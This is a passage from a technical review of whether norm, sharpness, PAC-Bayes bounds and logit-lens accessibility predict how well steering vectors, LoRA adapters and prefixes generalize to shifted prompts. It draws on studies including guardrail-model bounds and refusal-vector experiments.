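Training for flatness helped. SAM beat the low learning rate alone by 6.6, 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points. On a real robot arm, average success across five tasks rose from 13.8% to 36.3%.

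Lower measured sharpness also goes with higher success across the six runs, each from a different method, but most of the correlation comes from the two SAM runs at the top and the LoRA run at the bottom. The rank correlation between low sharpness and success is 0.77 on LIBERO-PRO, 0.94 on LangGap and 0.77 on LIBERO-CF. Between the two SAM runs, the sharper one did better on all three benchmarks. Among the three fully fine-tuned runs without SAM, the less sharp run did better in five of nine pairwise comparisons, about what guessing would give. The LoRA run was also the worst on the original training tasks, where it scored 8.1 points below the standard model while the other five runs were within 2 points of it, so checking success on those tasks would have flagged it without any need to measure sharpness.

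Measuring the sharpness of only part of a model can also be misleading. Zhang and Bisk found that the component that produces the robot's movements was by far the sharpest. Applying SAM to that component alone made it flatter, but success on LIBERO-PRO stayed at about 37%, compared with 42.2% when they applied SAM to the whole model. A LoRA adapter or steering vector also changes only part of a model, so even if the intervention is flat, the rest of the model may still respond poorly to a new instruction.

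None of these studies trains many vectors, prefixes or adapters for one behaviour with the same method and then tests whether sharpness predicts which ones work on shifted prompts. The closest is the experiment with 50 BERT models, in which sharpness predicted almost nothing.

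## PAC-Bayes bounds: combining fit, size and stability

A PAC-Bayes bound combines an intervention's training error with its size (norm) and its response to small changes (sharpness), because neither norm nor sharpness measures both. The result is an upper limit on the expected error on new prompts. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and Bayes refers to the two probability distributions in the formula. Recent bounds are within a few percentage points of the true error for some text prompts and heavily compressed adapters. However, the limit covers only held-out prompts, and the candidate with the lowest limit may not have the lowest error.

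### The formula

One standard version is

error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

- P, the prior, is a probability distribution over possible interventions. Someone has to fix it without using the training prompts.
- Q, the posterior, is a distribution chosen after training. For a steering vector it is usually the learned vector plus random noise, so error(Q) is the average error of noisy copies of the vector, not the error of the vector itself.
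- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over interventions that follow Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as training moves Q away from the prior.
- n is the number of training prompts, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. With δ = 0.05, the limit holds for at least 95% of the training sets that the source could produce.

The error must lie between 0 and 1, as the fraction of wrong answers does. The bound holds for every Q at once, so people can train by any method and look at the results before choosing Q.

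### Norm and sharpness together

Suppose P is Gaussian noise around zero, with standard deviation σ in every entry, and Q is the same noise around the learned vector v. For any vector u, the constants in the two densities cancel, which leaves

ln(Q(u)/P(u)) = (‖u‖² − ‖u − v‖²) / 2σ² = (2u·v − ‖v‖²) / 2σ²

Under Q, the average of u is v, so the average of u·v is ‖v‖². Therefore

KL(Q‖P) = ‖v‖² / 2σ²

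With a prior centered at zero, the norm ‖v‖ enters the bound as the distance from the prior's center. For a prefix or an adapter, the prior can be centered at the initial values instead, and the distance from those values then replaces ‖v‖.

Sharpness enters through the training error of the noisy copies, which equals the training error of v plus the average sharpness at radius σ. Raising σ makes the norm cheaper, but it also raises the sharpness term. For small σ at a minimum of the training loss, average sharpness is about ½σ²T, where T is the sum of the curvatures. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses the same approximation in a bound for transformers with zero training loss. If we leave out the logarithm and choose the best σ, norm and sharpness together add about

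1.5 × (T‖v‖² / 4n)^(1/3)

The ranking then depends on the product T‖v‖², the same combination as κ in the bound by Zou and colleagues. A long vector can therefore rank above a short one if the loss around the long one is flat enough.

The choice of σ matters because the prior contains σ and has to be fixed in advance. Trying K values from a list fixed in advance is allowed, but this adds ln K to the KL term. The table gives the bound for two invented vectors with no training error, 250 training examples and δ = 0.05.

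| Vector | Length | Sum of curvatures | Bound at σ = 0.3 | Bound at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.72 | 1.01 |

The short vector has the lower bound when there is little noise, and the flat one does when there is more. Two researchers could therefore compute "the PAC-Bayes bound" for the same pair and choose different vectors because they used different noise levels.

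Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, split the bound into these parts and argue that sharpness cannot ensure generalization unless the norm is also controlled to some degree. They trained image classifiers to fit the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly, along with a varying number of extra photographs with random labels. Test error rose with the number of random labels. Training error could not distinguish these networks, and sharpness predicted their test error poorly. Norm was a better predictor, and so were norm and sharpness together, since at a given sharpness, networks with higher test error had larger norms. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the joint measure fell as networks widened to 128 hidden units but did not explain why even wider networks kept improving. Both experiments used ordinary test images,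 and a change in the number of random labels creates a far cruder difference between networks than a change of random seed.

### A steering vector of length 10

For a vector of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions, with 250 training examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the formula is about 6.4, and the rest of the bound depends on σ. Noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, which here is 64σ.

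| σ | KL | Added term | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.34 | 64 |
| 0.156 | 2,048 | 2.03 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 3.16 | 6.4 |

At σ = 1, the noise is more than six times as long as the vector v, so a noisy copy has a cosine of only about 0.15 with v. The added term looks informative at this noise level, and the bound would be useful if noisy copies kept a low training error. That would require later layers to ignore nearly all random directions, which seems unlikely because in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a perpendicular vector no longer than the original changed the logits at least half as much.

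At σ = 0.1 the noise is shorter than the vector, but the added term exceeds 3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules out nothing.

The middle row is an instance of a general rule. When the noise is as long as the vector v, σ = ‖v‖/√d and the KL is d/2, whatever the length of v. With 4,096 dimensions, reducing the added term to 0.1 would take about 103,000 training prompts. The added term is larger for interventions with more parameters. With 250 examples and noise as large as the learned change, it is 6.4 for a ten-token soft prompt and 8.1 for a rank-8 adapter on one matrix of the example model.

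A held-out test gives a far lower limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance (δ = 0.05) that a fixed vector's true error exceeds its error on n = 250 held-out prompts by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.08. But the PAC-Bayes bound needs no labelled prompts beyond those used in training.

### Text prompts and a language-model prior

The noise is not needed when the possible interventions can be listed, as text prompts can. Q can then put all its probability on the chosen prompt h, so KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) and the bound applies to h itself. The bound is tighter when the prior P gave h more probability.

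*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior. The prompts were short texts, one for each class, and CLIP classified each image by finding the text that matched it best. A greedy search built each prompt one token at a time, adding whichever token gave the lowest training error. The table gives results for a large version of CLIP. The ImageNet prompts were written by people.

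| Images | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 26.6 |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 7.0 | 11.5 | 26.0 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 51.4 | 54.7 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 25.6 | 31.9 |

These bounds are informative. The best earlier bound for ImageNet with a prior fixed independently of the data was 93.0%. The new bounds rely on the assumption that CLIP was not trained on the images used to choose the prompts. Akinwande and colleagues could not check this because CLIP's training data are not public, and the same doubt would apply to many language models.

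They also report that the prompts with the best bound usually do best on test images. They ran the search 100 times with different prompt lengths and amounts of data, but give no rank correlation. The bound includes the training error, which may explain most of this agreement. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and OfficeHome, for example, the searched prompts have a lower bound and a lower test error than the handwritten ones, but they also have a lower training error. On fMoW, the searched prompts again have the lower bound and training error, but the handwritten ones have the lower test error. The fMoW comparison is doubtful, because the reported error of the handwritten prompts is 72.5% in training and only 40.2% on the test, which suggests a misprint or two different kinds of data.

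With a few hundred examples, the prior has to be much better. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments, using 150 to 300 examples. They conditioned the prior on a short description of the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. An automated search for a low bound then chose the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. (The square-root formula gives about 40% for the same inputs, but Madras and colleagues used another version.) Without the task description, the search chose a different prompt, with a test error of 14.9% and a bound of 88.2%.

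They also tried a prior they had tuned on prompts from an earlier search. This produced the lowest test error, 10.4%, but a looser bound of 69.5%. The guarantee holds for a tuned prior only if it was tuned on separate data from those used to measure the training error, or if the formula accounts for the overlap.

The bound ranked these prompts better than training error did. The prompt with the lowest training error, 8.7%, was a long definition of hate speech that the search had chosen for accuracy alone, and its test error was 14.1%. The two prompts with the lowest bounds both had lower test errors. But there were only five different prompts, the priors differed between them, and the 95% intervals for the test errors all overlap.

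None of this transfers directly to a soft prompt. Its vectors need not match any word, so a language model assigns them no probability.

### Adapters described in a few thousand bits

The possible adapters can also be listed if their parameters are rounded to a few allowed values. A suitable prior gives an adapter with a b-bit description a probability of about 2^(−b). The KL is then about b ln 2, or 0.69 per bit, plus a small term for encoding the description's length.

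With 250 examples and δ = 0.05, an added term of 0.3 allows only about 56 bits, not enough for four 16-bit numbers. A steering vector with 4,096 such numbers takes 65,536 bits, and its added term would be 9.5.

Two studies from 2026 therefore use TinyLoRA, a method that trains only a handful of numbers for each weight matrix or layer. The weight change is

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the frozen matrix, and P₁ to P_u are fixed random matrices. Anyone with the frozen model and the random seed can rebuild them, so the description needs little more than the numbers v₁ to v_u.

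Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. They worked with Qwen3.5-4B in four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter, the teacher, by reinforcement learning.
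2. Train a TinyLoRA student with 3,984 numbers to imitate the teacher on the student's own responses.
3. Round each of the student's numbers to one of five values.

The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher can be any size. The finished descriptions were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long, and the training sets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million examples. In mathematics, 7,726 bits and 456,285 examples add a term of about 0.08 to the bound.

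For rewards, the bound is a lower limit, and in all four domains it was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the model without an adapter. On database queries, the reward was 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed query. The guaranteed average reward was 0.56 and the measured average was 0.64, while the untrained model scored 0.04. Zhu and colleagues used the bounds to certify one student per domain and to compare training procedures, but did not test whether the bounds could rank several students for the same domain. They chose the learning rate by training reward.

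Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compressed adapters much further in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They adapted five guardrail models, which judge whether another model's response is safe, on datasets with as few as 792 examples. Their version, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all the rounded numbers instead of one per layer. The smallest adapter for Llama-Guard-3-8B has 32 two-bit numbers and one 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits, compared with 576 if each layer had its own scale. For 80 bits and 792 examples, the square-root formula gives an added term of about 0.20.

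Ordinary LoRA adapters took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even the shortest would add about 0.97 to the bound on the largest dataset (300,567 examples), and every bound for ordinary LoRA was vacuous.

### What happens when the prompts change

All these bounds assume that the training prompts and the future prompts are independent draws from one source. Ten rewordings of each of 25 questions do not count as 250 independent examples. The shifts that matter here are changes to the system prompt, the distribution of prompts and the model that writes the responses, and Lamb and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover any of them.

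The bound weakens only a little if a few future prompts come from a different distribution from the training prompts. If a share s of future prompts does, and the bound for the rest is b, the overall error is at most (1 − s)b + s. For example, a bound of 0.17 rises to about 0.25 when 10% of prompts come from a different distribution, and to 1 when all of them do.

Domain-adaptation theory, which studies learning from one source for use on another, adds terms for the shift. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, restate an influential bound by Ben-David and colleagues for tasks with two possible answers:

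shifted error(h) ≤ original error(h) + D + μ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate interventions, between how often the two disagree on shifted prompts and how often they disagree on the original ones. The last term, μ, is the lowest total error that any single candidate achieves on the two sources together. If no candidate does well on both, μ is large and the bound guarantees little.

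Estimating D requires a sample of shifted prompts but not their answers, whereas estimating μ requires answers from both sources. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes that without those answers, people assume μ is small. Like the shift term in the bound by Zou and colleagues, D and μ are the same for every candidate, so they don't help rank the candidates even when they are known.

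The PAC-Bayes version replaces the worst pair with an average over Q, which can differ from one intervention to the next. Draw two noisy copies of a vector at random. With two possible answers, the copies disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

average error = ½ × (how often they disagree) + (how often both are wrong)

The invented figures below show why unlabelled prompts are not enough.

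| Prompts | Copies disagree | Both wrong | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Shifted, first possibility | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Shifted, second possibility | 30% | 40% | 55% |

Someone with the new prompts can measure the 30%. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) bounds the error in estimating the change in disagreement from samples of both sources, which adds another KL term. Distinguishing the second row from the third requires labelled answers, because a vector that had learned to favour Yes could be wrong on every reworded question while its copies all agreed.

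Germain and colleagues derive a second bound, which uses disagreement on the shifted prompts and reweights the original errors to match the new distribution. This bound needs a further term for shifted prompts that the original source could never produce. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes this term as the risk in the part of the new domain where the original data are uninformative. If every shifted prompt contains a system message that never occurred in training, the term covers the whole new domain.

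Zhu and colleagues obtain guarantees across their four domains by testing each student on labelled examples from the new domain. Description length drops out of the formula because these examples played no part in choosing the student. The guarantees therefore rely on an ordinary held-out test, not a training-time signal. Students with shorter descriptions also showed no sign of transferring better. The mathematics student had the second-longest description but transferred best, with a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the untrained model's accuracy. However, four students trained on different subjects are too few to establish whether description length predicts transfer.

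### A valid limit and a useful ranking

A bound is valid if the true error lies below it. It ranks candidates well if those with lower bounds have lower true errors. Neither property implies the other, as an example with three hypothetical adapters shows.

| Adapter | True error | Loose bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.12 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3.15 | 0.16 |

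The loose bound ranks the adapters correctly, although it is useless as a guarantee. The tight bound is at most 0.04 too high but wrongly ranks adapter 2 ahead of adapter 1.

Some bounds, like the rank-based limit that Cadenhead and colleagues use, cannot rank similar candidates. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the generalization gap of a type of LoRA grows roughly as √(r/N), for rank r and N examples. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives a limit for text prompts that depends mainly on their length and the number of examples. Both results are more useful for deciding how much data to collect than for ranking candidates.

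The experiments on guardrail models clearly show that choosing the method with the tightest bound can mean choosing the worse method. Lamb and colleagues compared adapters on five models and four datasets, with two measures of error. In all 40 comparisons, LoRA-GT had the tightest bound but a higher test error than ordinary LoRA. They report the LoRA setting that did best on the test, which slightly favors LoRA. Akinwande and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with 20 images per class. Their searched prompts had a bound of 63% and a test error of 13.8%, while a linear classifier on CLIP's features had a bound of 259% and a test error of 3.8%.

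Within one method, how well the bound ranks models by test error depends on the amount of data. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the LoRA-GT bound and test error across the five guardrail models, calculated from the reported results.

| Dataset | Examples | LoRA-GT bounds | LoRA-GT test errors | LoRA test errors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.3 |
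| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.4 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.97 |

With 300,567 examples, the complexity penalty is tiny, so the bound is close to the training error, which predicts held-out error very well at that sample size. With a few hundred examples, a difference of some bits in complexity can outweigh a real difference in fit. Each correlation is computed from only five models, and choosing a base model is a different task from choosing between runs.

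For five LoRA-GT adapters that differ only in their random seed, the descriptions should have almost the same length. Their bounds would then rank them in the same order as their training errors, adding no new information. The Gaussian version could separate them because it responds to norm and sharpness, but it is the version that becomes vacuous at realistic noise levels. A vacuous bound might still rank the adapters well, though PAC-Bayes measures had mixed success with image classifiers. No published study appears to have computed the bound for several separately trained vectors, prefixes or adapters for one behaviour and compared the resulting ranking with their results on shifted prompts.

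## What the frozen model already represents

Norm, sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds all describe the numbers that training produces. A rival view holds that these matter less than whether the frozen model already encodes the behaviour in a form the intervention can reach. On this view, almost any reasonable vector should work on new prompts if the model has such an encoding, and even a small, flat solution will fail without one.

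Some earlier findings fit this view. Steerability seems to be mostly a property of the dataset, and vectors from very different training prompts often perform about equally well. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that outcomes varied more between concepts than between prompts, based on 1.4 million steered responses covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. In Gemma-2-2B-it, averaged vectors succeeded in 12% of attempts for surface features such as emojis, but in 30% for features such as giving an explicit warning. However, the 50 prompts all came from one collection, so they may have varied less than shifted prompts would.

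### Applying the output layer early

The last step of a language model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a logit for every token. All layers share one residual stream, so researchers can apply this step to the activation at any layer, a technique called the logit lens. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses it to forecast steering:

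1. Collect prompts about one concept that have a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", with the answer "France".
2. At each layer, apply the output step to the activation and find the token with the highest logit.
3. Count the share of prompts for which that token is the correct answer. This share is the layer's output-layer accessibility.
4. Choose one answer and build an averaged steering vector at each layer, from prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers.
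5. Add the vector to the prompts with other answers and record how much the probability of the chosen answer rises.
6. Compare the concept's highest accessibility at any layer with its largest rise in probability.

The forecast itself needs only the first three steps, which involve no training or steering.

Billa tested it on 24 controlled families of prompts. Each family contrasts two one-token answers, with about 22 items per answer and the same templates for both. In five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation across families between peak accessibility and the steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B.

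| Concept | Peak accessibility | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Metal or wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Even or odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Hot or cold | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| Ancient or modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Accessibility in Gemma-2-2B also predicted the steering effect in two larger models, with correlations of 0.85 for Qwen-7B and 0.88 for Llama-8B. A developer could therefore screen concepts on a small model before working with a large one.

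Billa's explanation is that the output step, C, is roughly linear, so that

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

Steering should then work when the wanted token scores high in C(v). For "even or odd", the wanted token ranked below 13,000th in C(v), which would explain why steering failed despite moderate accessibility.

Part of the high correlation comes from concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect. Among families with a peak above 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B (twelve families) and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B (nine families), and with so few families neither figure is clearly different from zero. In the other three models it stays between 0.84 and 0.93, so in at least some models the measure can do more than identify concepts that steering barely affects.

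### Three regimes

Low accessibility could mean that the concept is absent, or that it is present in a form the output layer cannot use. To tell these apart, Billa trains a small neural network to correct the activation before the output step, then measures accuracy again. The two accuracies define three regimes:

- If both are low, the model does not yet represent the concept at that layer, and Billa expects no steering method to work.
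- If only the corrected accuracy is high, the concept is present but does not line up with the output layer. Averaged vectors should fail, though a nonlinear method might succeed.
- If accessibility is high without any correction, an averaged vector should work.

For capital cities and other geographical facts in Gemma-2-2B, the best accessibility was only 0.28, while the corrected accuracy reached 1.00. The evidence is much stronger for the third regime than for the other two. Billa did not test whether nonlinear steering works for concepts in the second regime, and the failure of one small network in the first does not prove that every method would fail there.

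Other researchers have also found information that a model encodes but steering cannot exploit. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A linear classifier distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, yet 29 steering set-ups produced almost no improvement. About 88% of the direction associated with these errors overlapped with a general direction for correct versus incorrect answers, and steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. But the classifier was only 4.9 points more accurate than always guessing the more common class, so a weak signal may be part of the problem.

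Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection and steering more directly. They built a series of directions

w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small c, the direction takes that variation into account, which helps it to detect the concept. As c grows, w turns towards the ordinary mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

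The effect of steering can also depend on how consistently the model already answers a question. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The share of "I don't know" responses rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the model had been wrong and inconsistent across repeated attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering rarely corrected an error, even when the model had produced the right answer in another attempt.

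### Layer depth and noise sensitivity

Billa also used accessibility to choose a layer for each concept. The table gives the rise in probability in Gemma-2-2B at the layer chosen by each method. The accessibility method excludes the final layer, where the output step behaves oddly.

| Concept family | Best layer | Highest accessibility | Second-to-last layer | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
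| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the steering layer by accessibility worked well, but always steering at the second-to-last layer worked almost as well. Excluding the final layer also matters. In a comparison that allowed it, choosing by accessibility led to the final layer for geography, where steering achieved only 0.1% of the best effect.

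Both accessibility and the steering effect increase with depth, so depth alone could make them correlate. Across 130 combinations of layer and family, their rank correlation was 0.78. Controlling for layer number gave a partial correlation of 0.51, and the correlation remained significant in four of the five families. This control removes only a linear effect of depth. Accessibility was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply after layer 18, so some of the remaining correlation may still come from depth.

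Billa's noise-sensitivity measure estimates how much later layers amplify a small random change to the activation:

noise sensitivity = average of ‖f(h + εu) − f(h)‖ / ε

Here f maps the activation to the final logits, u is a random direction of length 1, and ε is 1% of the length of h. The average is over ten random directions. Unlike sharpness, this measure describes the frozen model before steering and is based on changes in the logits rather than in the training loss.

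Steering worked better at layers with lower noise sensitivity (pooled correlation −0.71). But Billa reports no control for depth in this analysis, and noise sensitivity often follows depth closely. For arithmetic, it fell at every step from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24. A change made at a later layer has fewer layers left to pass through, which may explain much of the correlation.

### From controlled concepts to ordinary behaviours

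All these results are for single-token answers. Formality, sycophancy and reluctance to answer have no single correct token, so accessibility is hard to define for them. Billa suggests averaging accessibility over the tokens of a longer answer or using a set of related tokens, but has not tested either systematically.

Steering also changes some behaviours at layers where Billa's factual concepts have no accessibility. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accessibility for those concepts was zero in the first 70–80% of layers. Yet Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment at layer 14 of 32 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. For refusal, Billa instead measured how well a direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Across layers, this separation correlated with the steering effect at 0.945. For factual concepts, however, trained classifiers separated the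 answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering had no effect. A developer with a new behaviour would not know in advance which measure to use.

The choice of concepts matters just as much. Across families with different numbers of answers, target groups and prompt formats, the correlation between accessibility and steering was only 0.18 (p = 0.54). Billa argues that these differences hide the real relationship, which is why the controlled families keep them constant. This is a reasonable way to study the mechanism. But the behaviours that developers want to compare usually differ in all these ways, so 0.18 may be closer to what they would see in practice. (A separate analysis of "all families" in Gemma-2-2B gives 0.86, but 24 of its 27 families are the controlled ones.)

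Billa did not test any vector under a new system message, wording or subject. The steering tests reused the prompts that had supplied one side of the average for the vector, so the results are not strictly held-out. Developers could remeasure accessibility on new prompts that differ in these ways, but it would then no longer be a training-time signal.

### Vectors from the model's own training data

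If the frozen model determines what steering can do, the data that shaped its behaviour might give the best vector. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea for refusal. Safety fine-tuning data often pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. These examples taught the model when to refuse, so the researchers expect the average difference between the two groups to match the model's own distinction.

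They support this with a theorem that makes two assumptions about the activations:

- The activations form an elliptical cloud, with equal density at equal distances from the centre once distance is adjusted for the shape of the ellipse.
- A flat boundary separates refusals from helpful answers perfectly, and one axis of the ellipse is perpendicular to that boundary.

The proof uses symmetry. Reflecting the cloud across that axis changes neither the density nor the class of any point, so sideways differences cancel and both class averages lie on the axis. The mean difference is therefore perpendicular to the boundary and gives the shortest route across it.

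The second assumption is demanding. If the boundary is at an angle to the cloud's axes, the mean difference generally does not point along the shortest route to the boundary. For example, if the cloud has variances of 4 and 1 along its two axes and the boundary is at 45 degrees to both, the cosine between the mean difference and the shortest route is 0.86. The proof applies to any data that meet the assumptions, so it does not show that fine-tuning data are special. It also does not establish that crossing the boundary makes the model refuse.

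The experiments used Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the datasets. For each dataset, Bodin and colleagues built a vector from 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers, then tested it on five benchmarks from other sources. The results are therefore evidence about shifted prompts, although many of the requests are similar in kind. The score is the share of prompts for which at least one strength of the vector switches the response between refusal and compliance without making it incoherent.

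| Data for the vector | In Tülu's fine-tuning data | Tülu (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| CoCoNot | Refusals only | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of fine-tuning | No | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 97.7 | 93.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 92.9 | 79.4 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 73.0 | 66.7 |

The first three datasets averaged 6.6 points more than the other four in Tülu, but 9.0 points more in Llama. If familiarity with the data were the reason, the advantage should have been larger in Tülu. Without Do-Not-Answer, the advantage in Tülu falls to 1.2 points. A CoCoNot vector built from refusals and helpful answers that were both in Tülu's fine-tuning data scored only 65.8%. Some datasets clearly produce better refusal vectors than others, and they rank similarly in both models (a rank correlation of 0.89),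 but training on them does not seem to explain the differences.

For models with undisclosed training data, Bodin and colleagues used membership inference, which estimates whether an example was in the training data, often from the probability the model assigns to it. In Tülu, vectors from the highest-ranked examples scored 97.4% to 97.9%, compared with an average of 96.6% for random selections. In Llama, they scored 48.9% to 88.5%, compared with 94.3% for random selections. The method is therefore risky when nobody knows whether the available examples include the model's training data.

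### What a prefix can select

For prefixes, there is a more precise theory of the frozen model's limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model trained on many kinds of sequence learns to work out which kind it is reading. On this view, a prefix acts as extra evidence, and the right prefix can make the model select one task that pretraining covered.

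Their example is a model pretrained on sequences of coin flips, where each coin has a random probability θ of landing heads and all values are equally likely. After a prefix of a heads and b tails, an ideal forecaster's belief about θ is proportional to

θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ

This distribution has a single peak at a/(a + b), so a long enough prefix with 20% heads selects a coin with θ = 0.2. But suppose the new task uses a coin with either θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.8, without revealing which. The correct belief then has two separate peaks, which no sequence of heads and tails can produce. The table shows how this affects the predicted chance of heads on the next flip.

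| Forecaster | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the two-coin task | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained, no prefix | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Pretrained, prefix of three heads and three tails | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Without a prefix, the forecast is too high after ten heads. With the balanced prefix, it is nearly right after ten heads but too low after one head.

The theory does not fully cover soft prompts, because they can take values that match no real coin flip. Genewein and colleagues therefore trained soft prompts of six vectors for a small transformer, repeating each run ten times. The soft prompts reached the best possible performance for a single coin with θ = 0.2, and performance fell only slightly on sequences four times as long as those in training. On the two-coin task, soft prompts improved the model but did not reach the best possible performance, even with 25 vectors,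 while LoRA and full fine-tuning did reach it.

The limit has exceptions. Soft prompts made an untrained transformer perform fairly well on the two-coin task, so they must do more than select behaviours learned in pretraining. However, performance fell quickly on sequences longer than those used in training. It is also hard to tell which tasks a large language model's pretraining covers, because a model trained on many texts that mix two tasks may treat the mixture as a single familiar task.

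Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, had already described a related limit inside the attention mechanism. With a one-vector prefix, the output of an attention head at a given token becomes

new output = p × (prefix value) + (1 − p) × (original output)

where p is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. If the inputs to the head are otherwise the same, the prefix cannot change how the remaining attention is divided among the words of the prompt. In their experiment, a small transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order could not learn descending order from a prefix, but it could from full fine-tuning. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves another limit for a one-layer transformer, using two examples that share a token.

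*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that prefixes perform badly because attention is fixed. It finds that prefixes can change attention patterns considerably, especially when they are long, and still perform badly. The two results are compatible, since a prefix always takes some attention away from the prompt and also changes the inputs to later layers.

### Behaviours, methods and individual runs

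These measurements are most useful for predicting which behaviours a vector can steer. Accessibility can rule out some one-token concepts before anyone builds a vector, and can suggest a late layer for steering the others. We don't know whether accessibility also predicts which concepts still respond when the prompts change.

The work on prefixes gives a reason to prefer a LoRA adapter to a prefix when the task is unlike anything in pretraining or requires the model to keep two possibilities open. The theory is less useful after training, because a prefix that cannot perform the task will usually also have a high training loss.

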